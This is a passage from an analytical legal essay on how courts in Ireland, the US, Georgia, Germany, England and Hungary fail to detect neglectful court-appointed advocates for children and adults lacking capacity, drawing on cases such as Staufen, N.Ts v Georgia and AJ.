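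An Irish example suggests how bad reports can go uncorrected even when parents oppose each other. The Law Society of Ireland's *Voice of children ‘muffled’ in adversarial break-ups* (2022) describes research by Simone McCaughren of Trinity College Dublin on disputes about contact with young children. Most judges got these children's views from "section 32 reports" by outside assessors. An assessor is not the child's advocate, but the judge relies on the assessor in much the same way. One family solicitor told the researchers that "beleaguered judges" followed the recommendations uncritically in "99.9% of cases", and that gross factual errors were rarely corrected. The solicitor added that this was "only my experience", and the figure is an impression rather than a count.

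The same research found that courts ordered parents to use an unregulated service and that the parents did not receive a copy of the report they had paid for. This may explain part of the solicitor's complaint. Parents who have not read a report cannot point out that it gives the wrong school or describes a visit that never took place, so the judge may look uncritical partly because nobody could tell them about such errors.

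### When everyone agrees

In adult guardianship cases in the United States, someone, often a relative, petitions a court to declare an adult incapable and appoint a guardian to make decisions for them. The court may appoint a lawyer as the adult's advocate at the hearing. That lawyer should be the petitioner's opponent, so if the lawyer agrees with the petition, nobody opposes it.

O'Sullivan and Hoffmann, in *The Guardianship Puzzle*, examined court files from four Maryland counties and surveyed judges there. Maryland law prescribed an adversarial procedure. The adult had a right to a lawyer, to a jury and to cross-examine witnesses, and the petitioner had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the adult lacked capacity and that nothing less restrictive would work. In practice, some courts granted guardianships without a hearing, and in other cases the lawyers agreed on every issue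 beforehand and the hearing took minutes. The adult rarely attended. The adult's lawyer frequently accepted everything the petitioner asked for without arguing for limits on the guardian's powers, and judges frequently gave guardians every available power, including some the petitioner had not requested.

Some of those lawyers may have investigated carefully and decided that their client needed a guardian. A short hearing doesn't show whether they did, because a lawyer who had done nothing would have produced the same one. Nobody in the courtroom had any reason to find out. The petitioner was getting what they wanted, and the judge had two lawyers in agreement and other cases waiting.

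A relative who might otherwise object to a neglectful lawyer is often the one petitioning for guardianship. According to *Guardianship determinations* (2021), the court-appointed guardian is in many cases both the petitioner and a family member. A daughter who petitions to become her father's guardian may mean well, but she is not going to complain that his lawyer accepted her petition too easily. In *The Wingspan of Wingspread*, Schmidt (2002) reviewed research on public guardians, the officials who serve people with nobody else, and concluded that the same office should not both petition and serve as guardian. He wanted to prevent "self-aggrandizement". Such a rule also leaves the petitioner with less to gain from a careless opposing lawyer.

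Schmidt quoted a briefing for a 2001 national conference on guardianship, which found no empirical evidence that appointing counsel made the proceedings more effective. He replied that effectiveness might be the wrong test, because a hearing without effective representation is inherently unfair to the person it concerns. That is a good argument for giving everyone a lawyer, but the Maryland files suggest that appointing one does little by itself to expose neglect. Schmidt also endorsed O'Sullivan's view that the lawyer should argue hard for what the client wants, since otherwise the client has no voice. A lawyer who did so would at least create a disagreement, and the petitioner would then have to produce evidence.

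He cited experiments in which people were more satisfied with adversarial hearings than with inquisitorial ones, even when they lost. But these experiments measure whether people feel fairly treated, and someone whose lawyer quietly did no work may still feel that way, particularly if the lawyer was pleasant.

Reporters noticed much of what had gone wrong in these cases. In 1987 Associated Press staff in every state investigated guardianship of the elderly. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), which published the results, 44% of the people facing guardianship had no lawyer, 49% were absent from their own hearings, and about 34% of the files contained no medical evidence. A companion article in the Los Angeles Times (1987) said the reporters had reviewed more than 2,200 cases. It also described a woman's hearing in a Fort Lauderdale boarding home, which took a few minutes and was unusual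 in that she had a hearing at all.

The reporters got this from court files, which can show that a person had no lawyer or that nobody submitted a medical report, but cannot easily show that a lawyer who attended had never met the client. The investigation was therefore much better at finding missing advocates than idle ones. The reporters also had no standing to raise their findings with the judges in those 2,200 cases, so they could only publish and hope that somebody changed the system.

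Congress held hearings over many years, but the problems persisted. In February 2003 the Senate Special Committee on Aging heard several "horror stories" about abusive guardianships. According to the opening statement at a later hearing, most state systems were still failing after 20 years of congressional hearings on elder abuse (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2006). The statement cited another newspaper investigation, a Los Angeles Times series on California's roughly 500 professional conservators, who managed more than $1.5 billion and faced little regulation. In November 2018 the committee was still reporting a need for better oversight (Senate Special Committee on Aging, 2018). These later inquiries were mostly about what guardians do after their appointment, not about lawyers' inactivity at the hearing, but a lawyer who asks awkward questions about a proposed guardian may prevent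 later abuse.

A court also cannot easily spot a pattern among its own cases. The *Guardianship Monitoring Survey Report* found that only about a quarter of the courts represented in the survey tracked complaints. Without such a record, a judge who receives a complaint about a guardian may not know about earlier ones.

### When a relative objects

Relatives sometimes have the knowledge and determination that everyone else lacks. In *Case of N.Ts. and Others v. Georgia* (2016), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, three brothers had gone to live with their maternal grandparents and aunts in Tbilisi after their mother died in November 2009. In January 2010 their father, who had a history of drug addiction and was in treatment, asked a court to return them to him. The judge told the state's Social Service Agency to appoint a representative for the boys and to assess both homes.

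A social worker visited the two homes and found both satisfactory. The agency took no part in the first hearing, at which the judge ordered the boys back to their father. On appeal it attended as an "interested party", but the Georgian code of civil procedure does not mention that status, and it gave the agency no procedural rights. In more than two years, the agency's staff met the boys only a few times, to write reports on their living conditions and state of mind.

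The relatives did much of what a diligent representative would have done. Their lawyer questioned psychologists, who advised against returning the boys to their father. The relatives appealed, and in February 2011 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor and sent the case back. It pointed out that courts had inquisitorial powers to establish the facts, and that the agency had to protect children's rights actively and do more than assess living conditions. The relatives then told the appeal court that the agency had not checked on the boys for more than a year. Social workers visited twice more, and the appeal court relied on their report when it ordered the boys to live with their father. By the time the Supreme Court rejected the relatives' last appeal in May 2012, no judge had heard any of the boys in person.

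Georgia had opposing parties and judges with powers of inquiry, but the relatives still got no further than the third step. They noticed that the agency was doing very little and told the judges, who largely relied on that same agency to make inquiries for them.

The aunt then complained to the European Court of Human Rights on the boys' behalf. The Georgian government argued that she had no right to, because the father was their only legal guardian and the agency had already represented them. If the Court had accepted this, the agency's appointment would have protected it from any complaint about how it had represented the boys. The Court let her proceed after considering whether she was close enough to the boys, whether they would lose effective protection without her complaint, and whether her interests conflicted with theirs. On the second point, it thought it unrealistic to expect the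 agency to help bring a complaint that was partly about the agency's own system.

In February 2016 the Court found that Georgia had violated the boys' right to respect for their family and private life. It gave their flawed representation as one of the main reasons and awarded them 10,000 euros jointly. Six years had passed since the first judge asked for a representative. The boys were still living with their relatives, as they wished, less because of their representative than because they had refused to leave both times officials tried to hand them over in 2012.

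The aunt was not a neutral witness. Several reports had concluded that the maternal family's hostility helped turn the boys against their father, and the European Court did not dispute this. But she had dropped any claim of her own and was complaining about procedure, so the Court saw no conflict of interest between her and the boys on that point. A relative who is wrong about where a child should live may still be right that the child's representative hardly ever came.

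Courts have long disagreed about how far to trust relatives. O'Sullivan and Hoffmann describe an old English rule that usually kept a person's next heir from taking charge of their care, to prevent "sinister practices". In 1851 a Maryland court dismissed the rule as a relic of barbarous times and said that close relatives were likely to show more affection and patience than strangers. Both views are reasonable, because an heir may want the person's money and also be the only one who visits often enough to make sure nobody else takes it.

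In July 2025, the Georgian government again asked the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to close the case of N.Ts, according to the Public Defender of Georgia's *Public Defender Submits Another Communication relating to the Case of N.Ts*. The Public Defender replied that the legislation had improved but that children's representation was still flawed in practice.

### Contest or cooperation

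Many reformers want family courts to be less adversarial, but some critics think this would remove a protection. Porter, Welch and Mitchell, in *Adversarialism in informal, collaborative, and 'soft' inquisitorial settings*, cite several works that warn about informal child welfare systems, including one by Amy Sinden from 1999. These critics argue that officials in such systems can pressure families into agreement, take the state's right to intervene for granted and leave disputed allegations unresolved for the sake of compromise. *The Empty Promise of the Fourth Amendment* similarly argues that informality and cooperation increase the power of child welfare agencies.

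Their concern is mainly for parents, but it also applies to a child with an idle guardian. A lawyer who asks for the guardian's visit dates will seem obstructive at a meeting where everyone is supposed to reach agreement, but the question is routine in a contested hearing.

*Adversarial Mythologies* (Hunter, 2003) challenged the belief, common among reformers in Britain and Australia, that lawyers and courts make family conflict worse. The research Hunter reviewed showed that lawyers were much less adversarial than people who represented themselves, and that litigation could produce better outcomes than mediation in some kinds of family dispute. Cutting legal aid did not necessarily lead people to choose mediation. If she is right, taking lawyers out of a case may remove the person who knows how to test a report while the hostility remains. But lawyers who are good at calming a dispute may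 let a weak report pass when challenging it would upset a settlement.

The main objection to adversarial procedure is that it focuses on the parents' quarrel. Murphy, who defends the adversary system, accepts much of this criticism. She describes custody cases in which the parent who better portrays the other as unfit wins, and cites research linking greater parental conflict to worse effects on children. She proposes strengthening the system and borrowing selected features from the newer problem-solving courts.

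Scotland has tried adding lawyers to a cooperative system. In its children's hearings, which are meant to be informal discussions, a panel of three trained volunteers decides whether a child needs compulsory supervision. Lawyers became more common there after the law extended legal aid in 2011. Porter and colleagues analysed the views of 66 people involved, including social workers, panel members and lawyers. They concluded that the hearings could accommodate an adversarial element, though with difficulty, and that it might protect rights and improve decisions. However, about 90% of the legal aid grants for representation went to parents and other relevant adults and only 10% to children, so most of the new scrutiny came from people with their own case to make.

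Opposing parents have little reason to expose a neglectful guardian when the child's problem is of no use to either of them. For example, a four-year-old whose parents are fighting over where he should live may stop talking at nursery. If each parent is afraid of being blamed, neither will mention it. A guardian who visited the nursery would soon hear about it, but if the guardian never goes, neither parent's lawyer has any reason to ask why.

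## When a judge's own inquiry exposes a neglectful advocate

When a four-year-old has stopped talking at nursery and neither parent wants to explain why, an inquisitorial judge can ask the staff. In Germany, section 26 of the FamFG, the act that has governed family procedure since September 2009, requires the court to establish the facts that matter for its decision, whether or not a party asks it to. A judge who does this thoroughly may also discover that the child's advocate, the Verfahrensbeistand, never contacted the nursery.

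### What the judge can do without a complaint

After a notorious abuse case in the town of Staufen, the Oberlandesgericht Karlsruhe, the Amtsgericht Freiburg and a county authority set out the judge's main tools in *Untersuchung der Kommunikation zwischen den beteiligten Behörden und Gerichten* (2018). In a child protection case, the judge normally has to appoint an advocate and hear the child and the parents in person. She must also hear the youth office (*Jugendamt*), the local child welfare authority, which is a party to the case and can read the file, make applications and appeal. She can call for files from the police and other courts, question witnesses and appoint an expert. She has to review long-lasting measures at reasonable intervals. If she decides not to intervene, she should normally review the case after three months.

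All of these tools are for investigating the child's situation, and the court does not supervise the advocate. His neglect becomes apparent only if the judge finds something he should have found.

| What the judge does | What she might learn about the advocate | Steps of exposure it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Hears the child in person | The child has never met him, or has an obvious problem that his report omits | Noticed, sometimes evidenced |
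| Calls for files | He missed facts that a few telephone calls would have produced | Noticed, evidenced |
| Appoints an expert | Somebody who has visited the home describes it quite differently | Noticed, evidenced |
| Hears the youth office | The social worker knows that he never visited | Noticed, evidenced, raised |
| Reviews the order later | The child is not doing as well as he predicted | Noticed late, acted on |

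The judge can raise the advocate's neglect herself and do the work he left undone. If she learns from the nursery that the boy has stopped talking, she may protect him without asking why his advocate didn't know. That is good for the boy, but the neglect stays hidden, and the advocate may neglect the next child too.

Expert reports are too expensive to use as a routine check. In *Bestandsaufnahme und Weiterentwicklung des FamFG im Bereich der Kindschaftssachen*, a study for a federal government report on families, Heilmann (2025) says that courts struggle to find qualified experts who can report quickly, and that a bill of around 20,000 euros for a report is no longer unusual. A judge is unlikely to spend that much to find out whether an advocate visited the child, since talking to the child is far cheaper.

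### Hearing the child in person

A six-year-old can tell the judge whether she has met her advocate and what they talked about. Under the FamFG, the advocate should also attend the hearing, so the judge can see whether the child seems to know him.

Meeting a baby can be useful to a judge even though the baby cannot answer questions. When German legislators extended the duty to hear children in 2021, they argued that a judge who sees an infant might notice signs of neglect at home, delayed development or fear. If the judge notices such signs and the advocate's report mentions none of them, the judge has a reason to ask when the advocate last saw the child.

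Where the meeting takes place affects what the judge can notice. Heilmann reports that judges mostly hear children at court, sometimes in a playroom, and thinks they will often lack the time to visit the child's home. A judge who stays at court does not see the bedroom or meet the neighbour who looks after the child. Similarly, a judge who visited Mrs Arden's bedside would see the rails and could talk to the staff, while one who met her in a courtroom would see only a confused woman in a wheelchair.

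Judges have often skipped hearing the child. Heilmann cites a 2017 study of child protection cases, edited by Münder, in which courts heard the child in 39.6% of cases, and a later pilot project in which they did so in 62.2%. *Kindgerechte Verfahren* (Coester-Waltjen, Lipp and colleagues, 2022) cites another study in which courts heard half the children. The three samples differ, so the figures do not show a trend.

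Some of the judges in Münder's study said they wanted to spare the child a hearing. Others saw no need for one because the advocate had already spoken to the child at length. Münder's study called this unacceptable. It also makes a neglectful advocate much harder to expose, because the judge gives up her best direct check on him when he says he has done his job. German case law does allow some reliance on the advocate. When a judge wants to skip a hearing that might harm the child, the Federal Court of Justice lets her consider how much she can learn from others, including the advocate.

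Advocates are often absent too. In the child protection proceedings Münder studied, courts had appointed an advocate in 84.6% of cases, but advocates attended only 58.5% of the children's hearings. An absent advocate may have seen the child the week before, and the Federal Constitutional Court has held that advocates have a right to attend but no duty to do so. Still, a judge can notice an advocate's absence without making any inquiries, and she could at least ask him when he visited the child.

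### The Staufen case

In Staufen, two courts with a duty to inquire never spoke to the boy whose safety they were deciding. His mother's boyfriend, whom the courts' report calls L., had served a prison sentence for sexual offences against young people. In January 2014, a month before his release, a court ordered that he could have contact with minors only with a parent or guardian present. In August 2016 it refused him permission to live with the mother and dismissed as unrealistic her claim that he was never alone with her son.

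In February 2017 the police found that he had moved in anyway, and on 3 March they told the youth office. Three of its staff visited the same day and agreed with the couple that L. would no longer sleep there. Ten days later the landlord told the police that L. was still living in the flat. On 14 March the youth office placed the boy with a foster family.

The mother consented to this and then changed her mind. On 23 March the youth office asked the family court in Freiburg for an expert assessment of her fitness as a parent. The court heard her and the youth office on 6 April, but it did not hear the boy, who was eight, or appoint an advocate for him. The youth office then proposed four conditions, which the court adopted on 11 April. The mother had to keep L. out of the flat, prevent him and her son from spending leisure time together, apply for family support and begin a psychiatric assessment.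 The boy went back to her the next day.

She appealed on 9 May. On 6 June a teacher phoned the youth office to report that the boy had told a schoolmate on the bus that he undressed at home and let L. look at him. The teacher had heard this from the schoolmate's mother. The youth office thought the report was too vague because it had passed through so many people. It also did not want the boy's mother to hear of it, so it told neither the police nor the appeal court.

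The appeal court in Karlsruhe heard the mother and the youth office on 25 July. It, too, did not hear the boy or appoint an advocate for him. Two days later it lifted the conditions about family support and psychiatric assessment. The mother had stopped contesting the other two conditions, which were supposed to keep L. away from her son, but neither the courts nor the youth office had checked whether she was obeying them.

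The police received an anonymous tip on 10 September and arrested the couple six days later. L. and the mother had abused the boy and offered him to other men for money. The charges covered May 2015 to the end of August 2017, so the abuse had gone on before, during and after the two sets of proceedings. In August 2018 a criminal court gave both long prison sentences.

The report should be read with some caution because the bodies involved wrote it. The appeal court's vice-president led the working group, and the other members were judges and county officials. They were asked to examine communication and the monitoring of court orders, and they concentrated on improving future cases. They stressed that no authority had any sign of actual abuse at the time of the proceedings and that the mother had seemed cooperative for years. An outside reviewer might have replied that both points made it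 more important to ask the boy.

But the group openly acknowledged the omissions. The law at the time already treated an advocate and a hearing as normal in such a case, and it required a court that appointed no advocate to explain why in its final decision. The group found no explanation in either court's file.

The Staufen case cannot show how well judges detect careless advocates, because the boy had no advocate. It does show that judges can fail to carry out a duty to inquire. A diligent advocate might have telephoned the school and learned what the teacher had heard. A careless one might have made matters worse, since a short report agreeing with the youth office would have made the file look complete. The working group warned that visits by a family support worker could create a similar illusion of control.

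A hearing might not have ended the abuse. By July the boy had said something to a schoolmate, so he might have said something to a judge. But his mother was one of his abusers, and he would have expected to go home with her afterwards.

### Missing advocates and the reforms of 2021 and 2022

Other children also went without an advocate. Heilmann reports that an evaluation of the FamFG for the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz) found in 2018 that courts had appointed no advocate in about a third of the cases where the law at that time indicated one. The ministry's own summary, *Abschlussbericht zum Forschungsvorhaben "Evaluierung der FGG-Reform"* (2018), was more positive, saying that the legislature had achieved its aims and that the act strengthened the rights of the people involved.

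The evaluation relied on a large survey of judges, lawyers, advocates and other practitioners, so the figure of a third may be partly an estimate. Coester-Waltjen and colleagues add that the evaluation did not cover child protection cases. The figure therefore comes mainly from disputes between parents and cannot show how common Staufen's omission was. Münder's figures are more relevant, and suggest that about 15% of children in protection cases had no advocate.

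Parliament changed the rules in two stages, partly in response to Staufen. Since 1 July 2021, courts must appoint an advocate in the most serious cases, such as when they may take custody from a parent or exclude a parent from contact. The new rule would probably have covered the Staufen boy, because the family court considered removing custody before deciding that this would be disproportionate. Courts must also hear children of any age and form a personal impression of them. In protection cases, a judge may skip this only for a serious reason, such as a danger to the child's health. Previously, the Federal Court of Justice expected courts to hear children from about the age of three.

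The second stage took effect on 1 January 2022 and deals with qualifications. Advocates now need basic knowledge of family law, knowledge of child development and the ability to talk with children. They must also attend further training at least every two years. Before the change, fewer than half of advocates had completed and documented any additional training. Family judges need similar knowledge, but a court can assign cases to a judge who is expected to acquire it soon. Heilmann points out that the parties cannot have an unqualified judge replaced.

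These changes are better at preventing courts from failing to appoint an advocate than at preventing appointed advocates from doing nothing. The file shows whether the court appointed anyone, and an appeal court can correct the omission. In December 2022 the appeal court in Brandenburg held that a child's young age could not conceivably justify leaving the child without an advocate. If an advocate is appointed but does nothing, the file still records the appointment. A certificate in child development makes it more likely that an advocate will understand what he sees when he visits a child, but it isn't evidence that he visited.

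There is little evidence of the reforms' effects. When Heilmann finished his study in November 2023, he knew of no newer figures on missing advocates and thought it too early to judge most of the changes. Coester-Waltjen and colleagues put the number of custody and contact cases at about 200,000 a year, but complain that there are hardly any statistics or good studies on how courts conduct them. A 2026 draft law may help because, according to the charity Deutsches Kinderhilfswerk, it contains rules on researchers' access to court files. With such access, researchers could compare advocates' reports with other records in the file and estimate how many advocates had visited the child.

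The same draft would weaken another of the 2021 changes, which requires appeal courts in the gravest protection cases to hear the child again even if they expect to learn nothing new. Under the draft, they could skip the second hearing under certain conditions. The victims' organisation WEISSER RING expressed concern about this proposal in its *Stellungnahme des WEISSEN RINGS zum Referentenentwurf Schutz von Opfern häuslicher Gewalt* (2026). Heilmann, however, objects that the current rule delays decisions for children already waiting in temporary placements and takes up time that judges and youth offices need elsewhere. He also notes that the old law already required the appeal court in the Staufen case to hear the boy, because the first court had not.

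An appeal is a rare chance for judges who have not yet formed a view of the case to see the child and the advocate together, though Heilmann is right that a compulsory second hearing will often be wasted. If parliament allows exceptions, they should depend on a full record of the first hearing. An advocate's assurance that the child has nothing to add should not be enough.

### Why a judge may not ask

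Lack of time is the most obvious reason. Coester-Waltjen and colleagues describe good hearings with children as labour-intensive and say that many family judges cannot find time even for training. In the pilot project that Heilmann cites, only 2 of 15 judges had trained in hearing children, although most of the group were experienced and unusually committed. Foreign studies suggest that such training makes children more willing to talk and their answers more useful. An untrained judge may spend twenty minutes with a frightened child, learn nothing about the advocate and conclude that nothing is wrong.

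A judge can also settle on one account too early. In Staufen, the first judge indicated at the only hearing that conditions seemed both necessary and sufficient. After reaching that view, the judge may have seen no need to ask the boy. In the experiment by Thibaut, Walker and Lind, a second presenter reduced decision makers' initial bias, but a second speaker is less likely to help when both present the mother as cooperative, and an idle advocate would have presented her the same way.

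A judge who fails to inquire may also escape notice. The child's advocate should object if the judge never hears the child. If there is no advocate, or he does nothing, only the parents and the youth office are left to object. The Staufen youth office could have appealed, but it had proposed the conditions itself. The working group thought that the cooperative style of German family proceedings tempts youth offices and courts to avoid appearing to disagree. It recommended that youth offices add lawyers to their teams so that the offices would argue for their own position in court.

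Heilmann explains that failing to hear a child is a serious procedural error, but that the parties can challenge it only when they appeal against the final decision. He also reports that youth offices and advocates very rarely use their right to complain about delay, even when it is bad for the child. Advocates may be reluctant to criticise a judge who also decides whom to appoint in the next case.

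The German judges' association (Deutscher Richterbund, 2026) points out that children can contact the court directly and that the duty of inquiry requires the judge to consider what they say. This safeguard can help a twelve-year-old who can write a letter, but not a toddler.

### Where no party wants to look

Despite these weaknesses, the main advantage of a judge-led inquiry remains that the judge can look for facts that every party would prefer to leave alone. The judge has less to lose from the truth than any of them. Parents may be afraid of blame, the youth office may be defending its earlier decisions, and the advocate may be hiding that he did nothing.

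While preparing for the hearing, the appeal court in the Staufen case requested the files of a separate criminal case against L., which arrived on 19 July 2017. The files showed that prosecutors had charged him with possessing child sexual abuse images, and that he had visited sites for such material on the darknet, a hidden part of the internet. Under adversarial procedure, the judges would probably never have seen these files, because the mother had no reason to produce them and the youth office did not know about the charge.

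The court could also have acted on them by imposing stricter protection than the first court had, even though only the mother had appealed and she wanted less. In an ordinary appeal, a court may not leave the person who appealed worse off, but this rule does not apply in German child protection cases.

Nothing in the record of the hearing on 25 July or in the decision two days later suggests that the court discussed the files or relied on them. The court had the files and the youth office had the teacher's account, but neither told the other at the hearing. The youth office might have taken the teacher's call more seriously if it had known what was in the files, and the judges might have sent for the boy if they had known about the call.

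## The Court of Protection, an inquisitorial court with appointed litigation friends

In the Staufen case, the judges had a duty to inquire but the boy had no advocate. The Court of Protection, the court for adults without mental capacity in England and Wales, can offer both. Its judges lead the "essentially inquisitorial" process that Baker J described, but they depend on the parties' lawyers much as other English judges do. If adversarial and inquisitorial procedure can make up for each other's weaknesses, they should do so in this court.

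*Litigation Friends or Foes?* (Ruck Keene, Bartlett and Allen, 2016) traces the mixture to the court's origins. When the court opened in its present form in 2007, it took over welfare cases from the High Court, where the person was normally a party and had a litigation friend. It also took over the work of the old Court of Protection, which was much more informal and often did without lawyers. One argument for the informal model was that it spared people visits from strangers they might not want to see. Mrs Arden might not have welcomed her advocate, but without a visit nobody outside the care home would have heard about the low bed.

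The new court kept some of that informality. The person became a party only if a judge ordered it. A party who could not conduct the case needed a litigation friend, most often the Official Solicitor.

### How the judge can investigate

Section 49 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 lets the judge order a report from the Public Guardian, a Court of Protection visitor, a local authority or an NHS body. Judges also sometimes meet the person the case is about. Nobody seems to publish a count of these reports and meetings, so it is hard to say how often judges use them.

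Local authority reports, advocates and visitors differ in how well they expose neglect. If the local authority wrote the care plan, its report will probably repeat the plan, and an advocate who copied the plan will look well informed. A visitor has no plan to defend and can ask the staff who else has been to see the person.

A judge may also have good reasons not to visit the person. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2025), a barristers' newsletter, describes a London hospital's application to stop tube-feeding a 73-year-old man who had had a stroke. The hospital invited McKendrick J to visit him, but the lawyers for the family and the Official Solicitor strongly objected. The judge declined, partly because a visit might confuse the man and partly because the judge already had a detailed account, including a note of a bedside visit by one of the Official Solicitor's staff.

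The Official Solicitor largely agreed with the family that the man, a devout Muslim, would have wanted treatment to continue. The judge agreed, departing from the views of two experienced doctors. The Official Solicitor had looked into the man's wishes and left a record for the judge to read. Some German judges do not hear a child themselves because the child's advocate has already done so, which is safe only when the judge can read what the advocate saw and heard.

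### When nobody argues the person's case

The court's rules require a litigation friend to act fairly and competently but give little other guidance on the role. Ruck Keene and colleagues argue that judges have filled the gap by giving litigation friends the job of a children's guardian, who investigates and advises the court on the options. The Court of Protection has no such guardian, so its judges look to the litigation friend for an independent assessment. Alastair Pitblado, then the Official Solicitor, accepted that he had to put a case to the court about the person's best interests as well as their capacity.

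An advocate who assesses the options may conclude that the person is wrong. Ruck Keene and colleagues say the person then faces two judges, the one who makes the decision and the advocate who decides whether to argue against it.

Their starkest example is DD, a woman in her mid-thirties with autism and a borderline learning disability, who was expecting her sixth child. She had hidden some of her pregnancies and clearly did not want antenatal checks or medical intervention at the birth. Health bodies and the local authority asked the court to authorise both, and later to authorise her sterilisation. The Official Solicitor, acting for DD, consented to the antenatal care and scan, including possible restraint, but made no recommendation about how she should give birth. He at first opposed an assessment of her capacity to decide about contraception, but later did not oppose forced entry to her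 home to carry it out. He also accepted that sterilisation was in her best interests. Nobody in court argued for what DD wanted, although the judge knew her wishes.

Ruck Keene and colleagues accept that DD's litigation friend took her interests seriously and made sure that the evidence was rigorously tested. But a system in which advocates may properly concede almost everything makes it hard to spot an advocate who concedes because he has not examined the case. DD's litigation friend changed his position and asked questions about the evidence, which at least showed that he was working, whereas an advocate who agrees with the authority from the start gives no such sign.

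Best-interests representation can reasonably be defended on the grounds that judges need independent advice in difficult cases and that some wishes make no sense as a legal argument. Ruck Keene and colleagues give the example of someone with advanced dementia who is determined to go back to a marital home sold forty years ago. Professional rules forbid lawyers from arguing a case that is not properly arguable. In *RP v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a litigation friend did not have to run an unarguable case for a mother in care proceedings about her daughter.

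Ruck Keene and colleagues reply that the mother in that case was not the person whose care the court was deciding. They add that people with capacity may insist on hopeless arguments until a judge stops them, and that judges in the Court of Protection have ample powers to stop such arguments too. They would require a litigation friend to argue for the person's wishes wherever these can be reliably identified. If a litigation friend thought those wishes seriously harmful, the court could appoint another lawyer to assess the options. Where nobody can work out what the person wants or would have wanted, the litigation friend should argue for whatever restricts the person least.

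This last proposal is the most important one for people who cannot speak. Mrs Arden's advocate would have had to look for something less restrictive than bed rails, and the judge could have asked him what he found. The proposal would also have shown the difficulty in calling her voiceless. She cannot discuss her case, but she tells people something about the rails by repeatedly climbing over them, and her advocate would have had to visit her to find that out.

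### A silent guardian in Hungary

In May 2025, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Martinez Fernandez v Hungary*, which resembles Mrs Arden's case more closely than DD's does. According to 39 Essex Chambers, an elderly woman with moderate dementia went to hospital feeling unwell and was then detained in a psychiatric hospital for six days. The hearing on her detention lasted 17 minutes. Her guardian ad litem had not visited her beforehand, although Hungarian law required it, and nothing indicated that he had learned about her circumstances. He said nothing on her behalf and, at the end, supported the hospital's request.

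The European Court held that a representative must inform the person of her rights, explore her wishes and defend her position. It also required national courts to supervise such representatives closely. This is stricter than the German rule, under which a child's Verfahrensbeistand works outside the court's supervision. The Court called poor performance by Hungarian guardians a systemic problem. It awarded the woman 4,000 euros in compensation and 5,000 euros for costs.

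The Hungarian judges watched the guardian sit through the hearing without making any submissions for his client, so they had evidence of neglect without needing a visitors' book. They saw no fault in his silence. Judges who are used to advocates doing nothing can therefore witness neglect without recognising it as a fault.

In its newsletter, 39 Essex Chambers called the ruling a helpful reminder to English litigation friends to find out what the person wants. Ruck Keene and Allen help edit the newsletter, so this is not independent support for their argument. The ruling does support their argument in detention cases, but it leaves open what an advocate should do when someone is entirely unable to express a coherent view.

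### AJ and the challenge that came late

Most detentions in English care homes begin without a court order, because the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards allow a local authority to authorise them. The detained person then has a representative, often a relative, who can ask the Court of Protection to review the authorisation. An independent advocate may also help.

*AJ v A Local Authority* (2015) concerned a woman in her eighties with dementia who had lived in an annexe at her niece's house. In 2013 she went into residential care, where she did not want to stay. The authority appointed the niece's husband as her representative, although he thought she should remain in care. He did not challenge her detention. The independent advocate did not press for a prompt challenge either, and months passed before the case reached the court.

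Baker J found that the authority had infringed AJ's rights. It should not have chosen a representative who was unlikely to support her challenge. It should also have checked whether the representative and the advocate were taking action, and considered taking the case to court itself if they were not. As Ruck Keene and colleagues explain, he reasoned that article 5(4) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives a detained person an unqualified right to have a court review the detention. A representative's belief that the person is better off in the home is no reason to withhold the challenge.

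The failure came to light because somebody eventually brought proceedings in AJ's name, with the Official Solicitor as her litigation friend. The claim covered the delay as well as the detention, so Baker J had to examine what each person had done and when. Until the proceedings began, the court's powers of inquiry were useless to her. The people around AJ knew that she objected, and the authority's records named her representative and showed his view of the placement. Exposure failed at the third step because the people with the right to raise the matter were the ones who had not acted.

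AJ could at least say that she wanted to go home. If she had stayed quiet, her representative's inaction would have looked like agreement, and perhaps nobody would have started the case.

### Deciding on paper

Local authorities can authorise detention only in care homes and hospitals. Elsewhere, for example in a supported flat, the Court of Protection must authorise it. Authorising detention became a much larger job in March 2014, when the Supreme Court decided *Cheshire West*. Its "acid test" covered anyone who lacked capacity to consent to their living arrangements, was under continuous supervision and control, and was not free to leave. The test applied even if the person seemed happy. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) describes a dramatic rise in applications under both schemes.

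Sir James Munby, the court's president, responded later that year in *Re X* by proposing a streamlined procedure. A judge could authorise an uncontested arrangement on paper, without a hearing and without making the person a party. An objection or another sign of difficulty would lead to a fuller process.

The main weakness of this plan is that the authority supplies the papers. If its staff describe a man as settled when he tries to open the front door every evening, the judge has no objection in front of her and no reason to order a hearing. She must still consider whether the arrangement is right, but all her information about it comes from the authority.

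In 2015 the Court of Appeal decided that it could not hear an appeal in *Re X*, because Munby had given general guidance rather than deciding an actual dispute. All three judges nevertheless said that the person concerned should be a party. Their remarks were not binding, and later that year Charles J took a different view in *Re NRA*. He held that in an uncontested case a suitable relative or friend could protect the person without the person becoming a party. The relative or friend would act as a "rule 3A representative", a role that new court rules had introduced in July 2015, and would check the care arrangements and tell the judge about any problems.

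This is cheaper than a litigation friend with a lawyer, and a relative who visits every week may notice more than either. But AJ's representative was also a relative, and the arrangement depends on somebody checking that the relative has no reason to want the placement to continue.

Many people had no suitable relative or friend to represent them. In *Re JM* (2016), Charles J held that the court could not properly authorise detention on paper when there was nobody independent to do the representative's job. He looked to the government for a solution and paused the cases until one was available. This avoided authorising detention without adequate safeguards, but the people concerned stayed where they were, without lawful authorisation and with nobody to speak for them. Hundreds of cases were waiting by 2018, when he accepted in *Re KT* that a court visitor could be used instead.

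A visitor reports to the judge and does not argue for the person, so *Re KT* replaced a missing advocate with a small inquiry. For somebody like Mrs Arden, this could be better than an advocate who does nothing, because the visitor's job is to go and look, and the court can tell from the report whether the visitor did so.

### The Supreme Court changes who gets scrutiny

On 2 June 2026, seven Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, holding that its acid test was wrong. Lawyers call the judgment AGNI, after the Attorney General for Northern Ireland, who had referred a question about a revised code of practice. *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, on Ruck Keene's website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, reproduces the justices' main reasons. A court must now look at the whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and how staff apply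 them, with no single factor being decisive.

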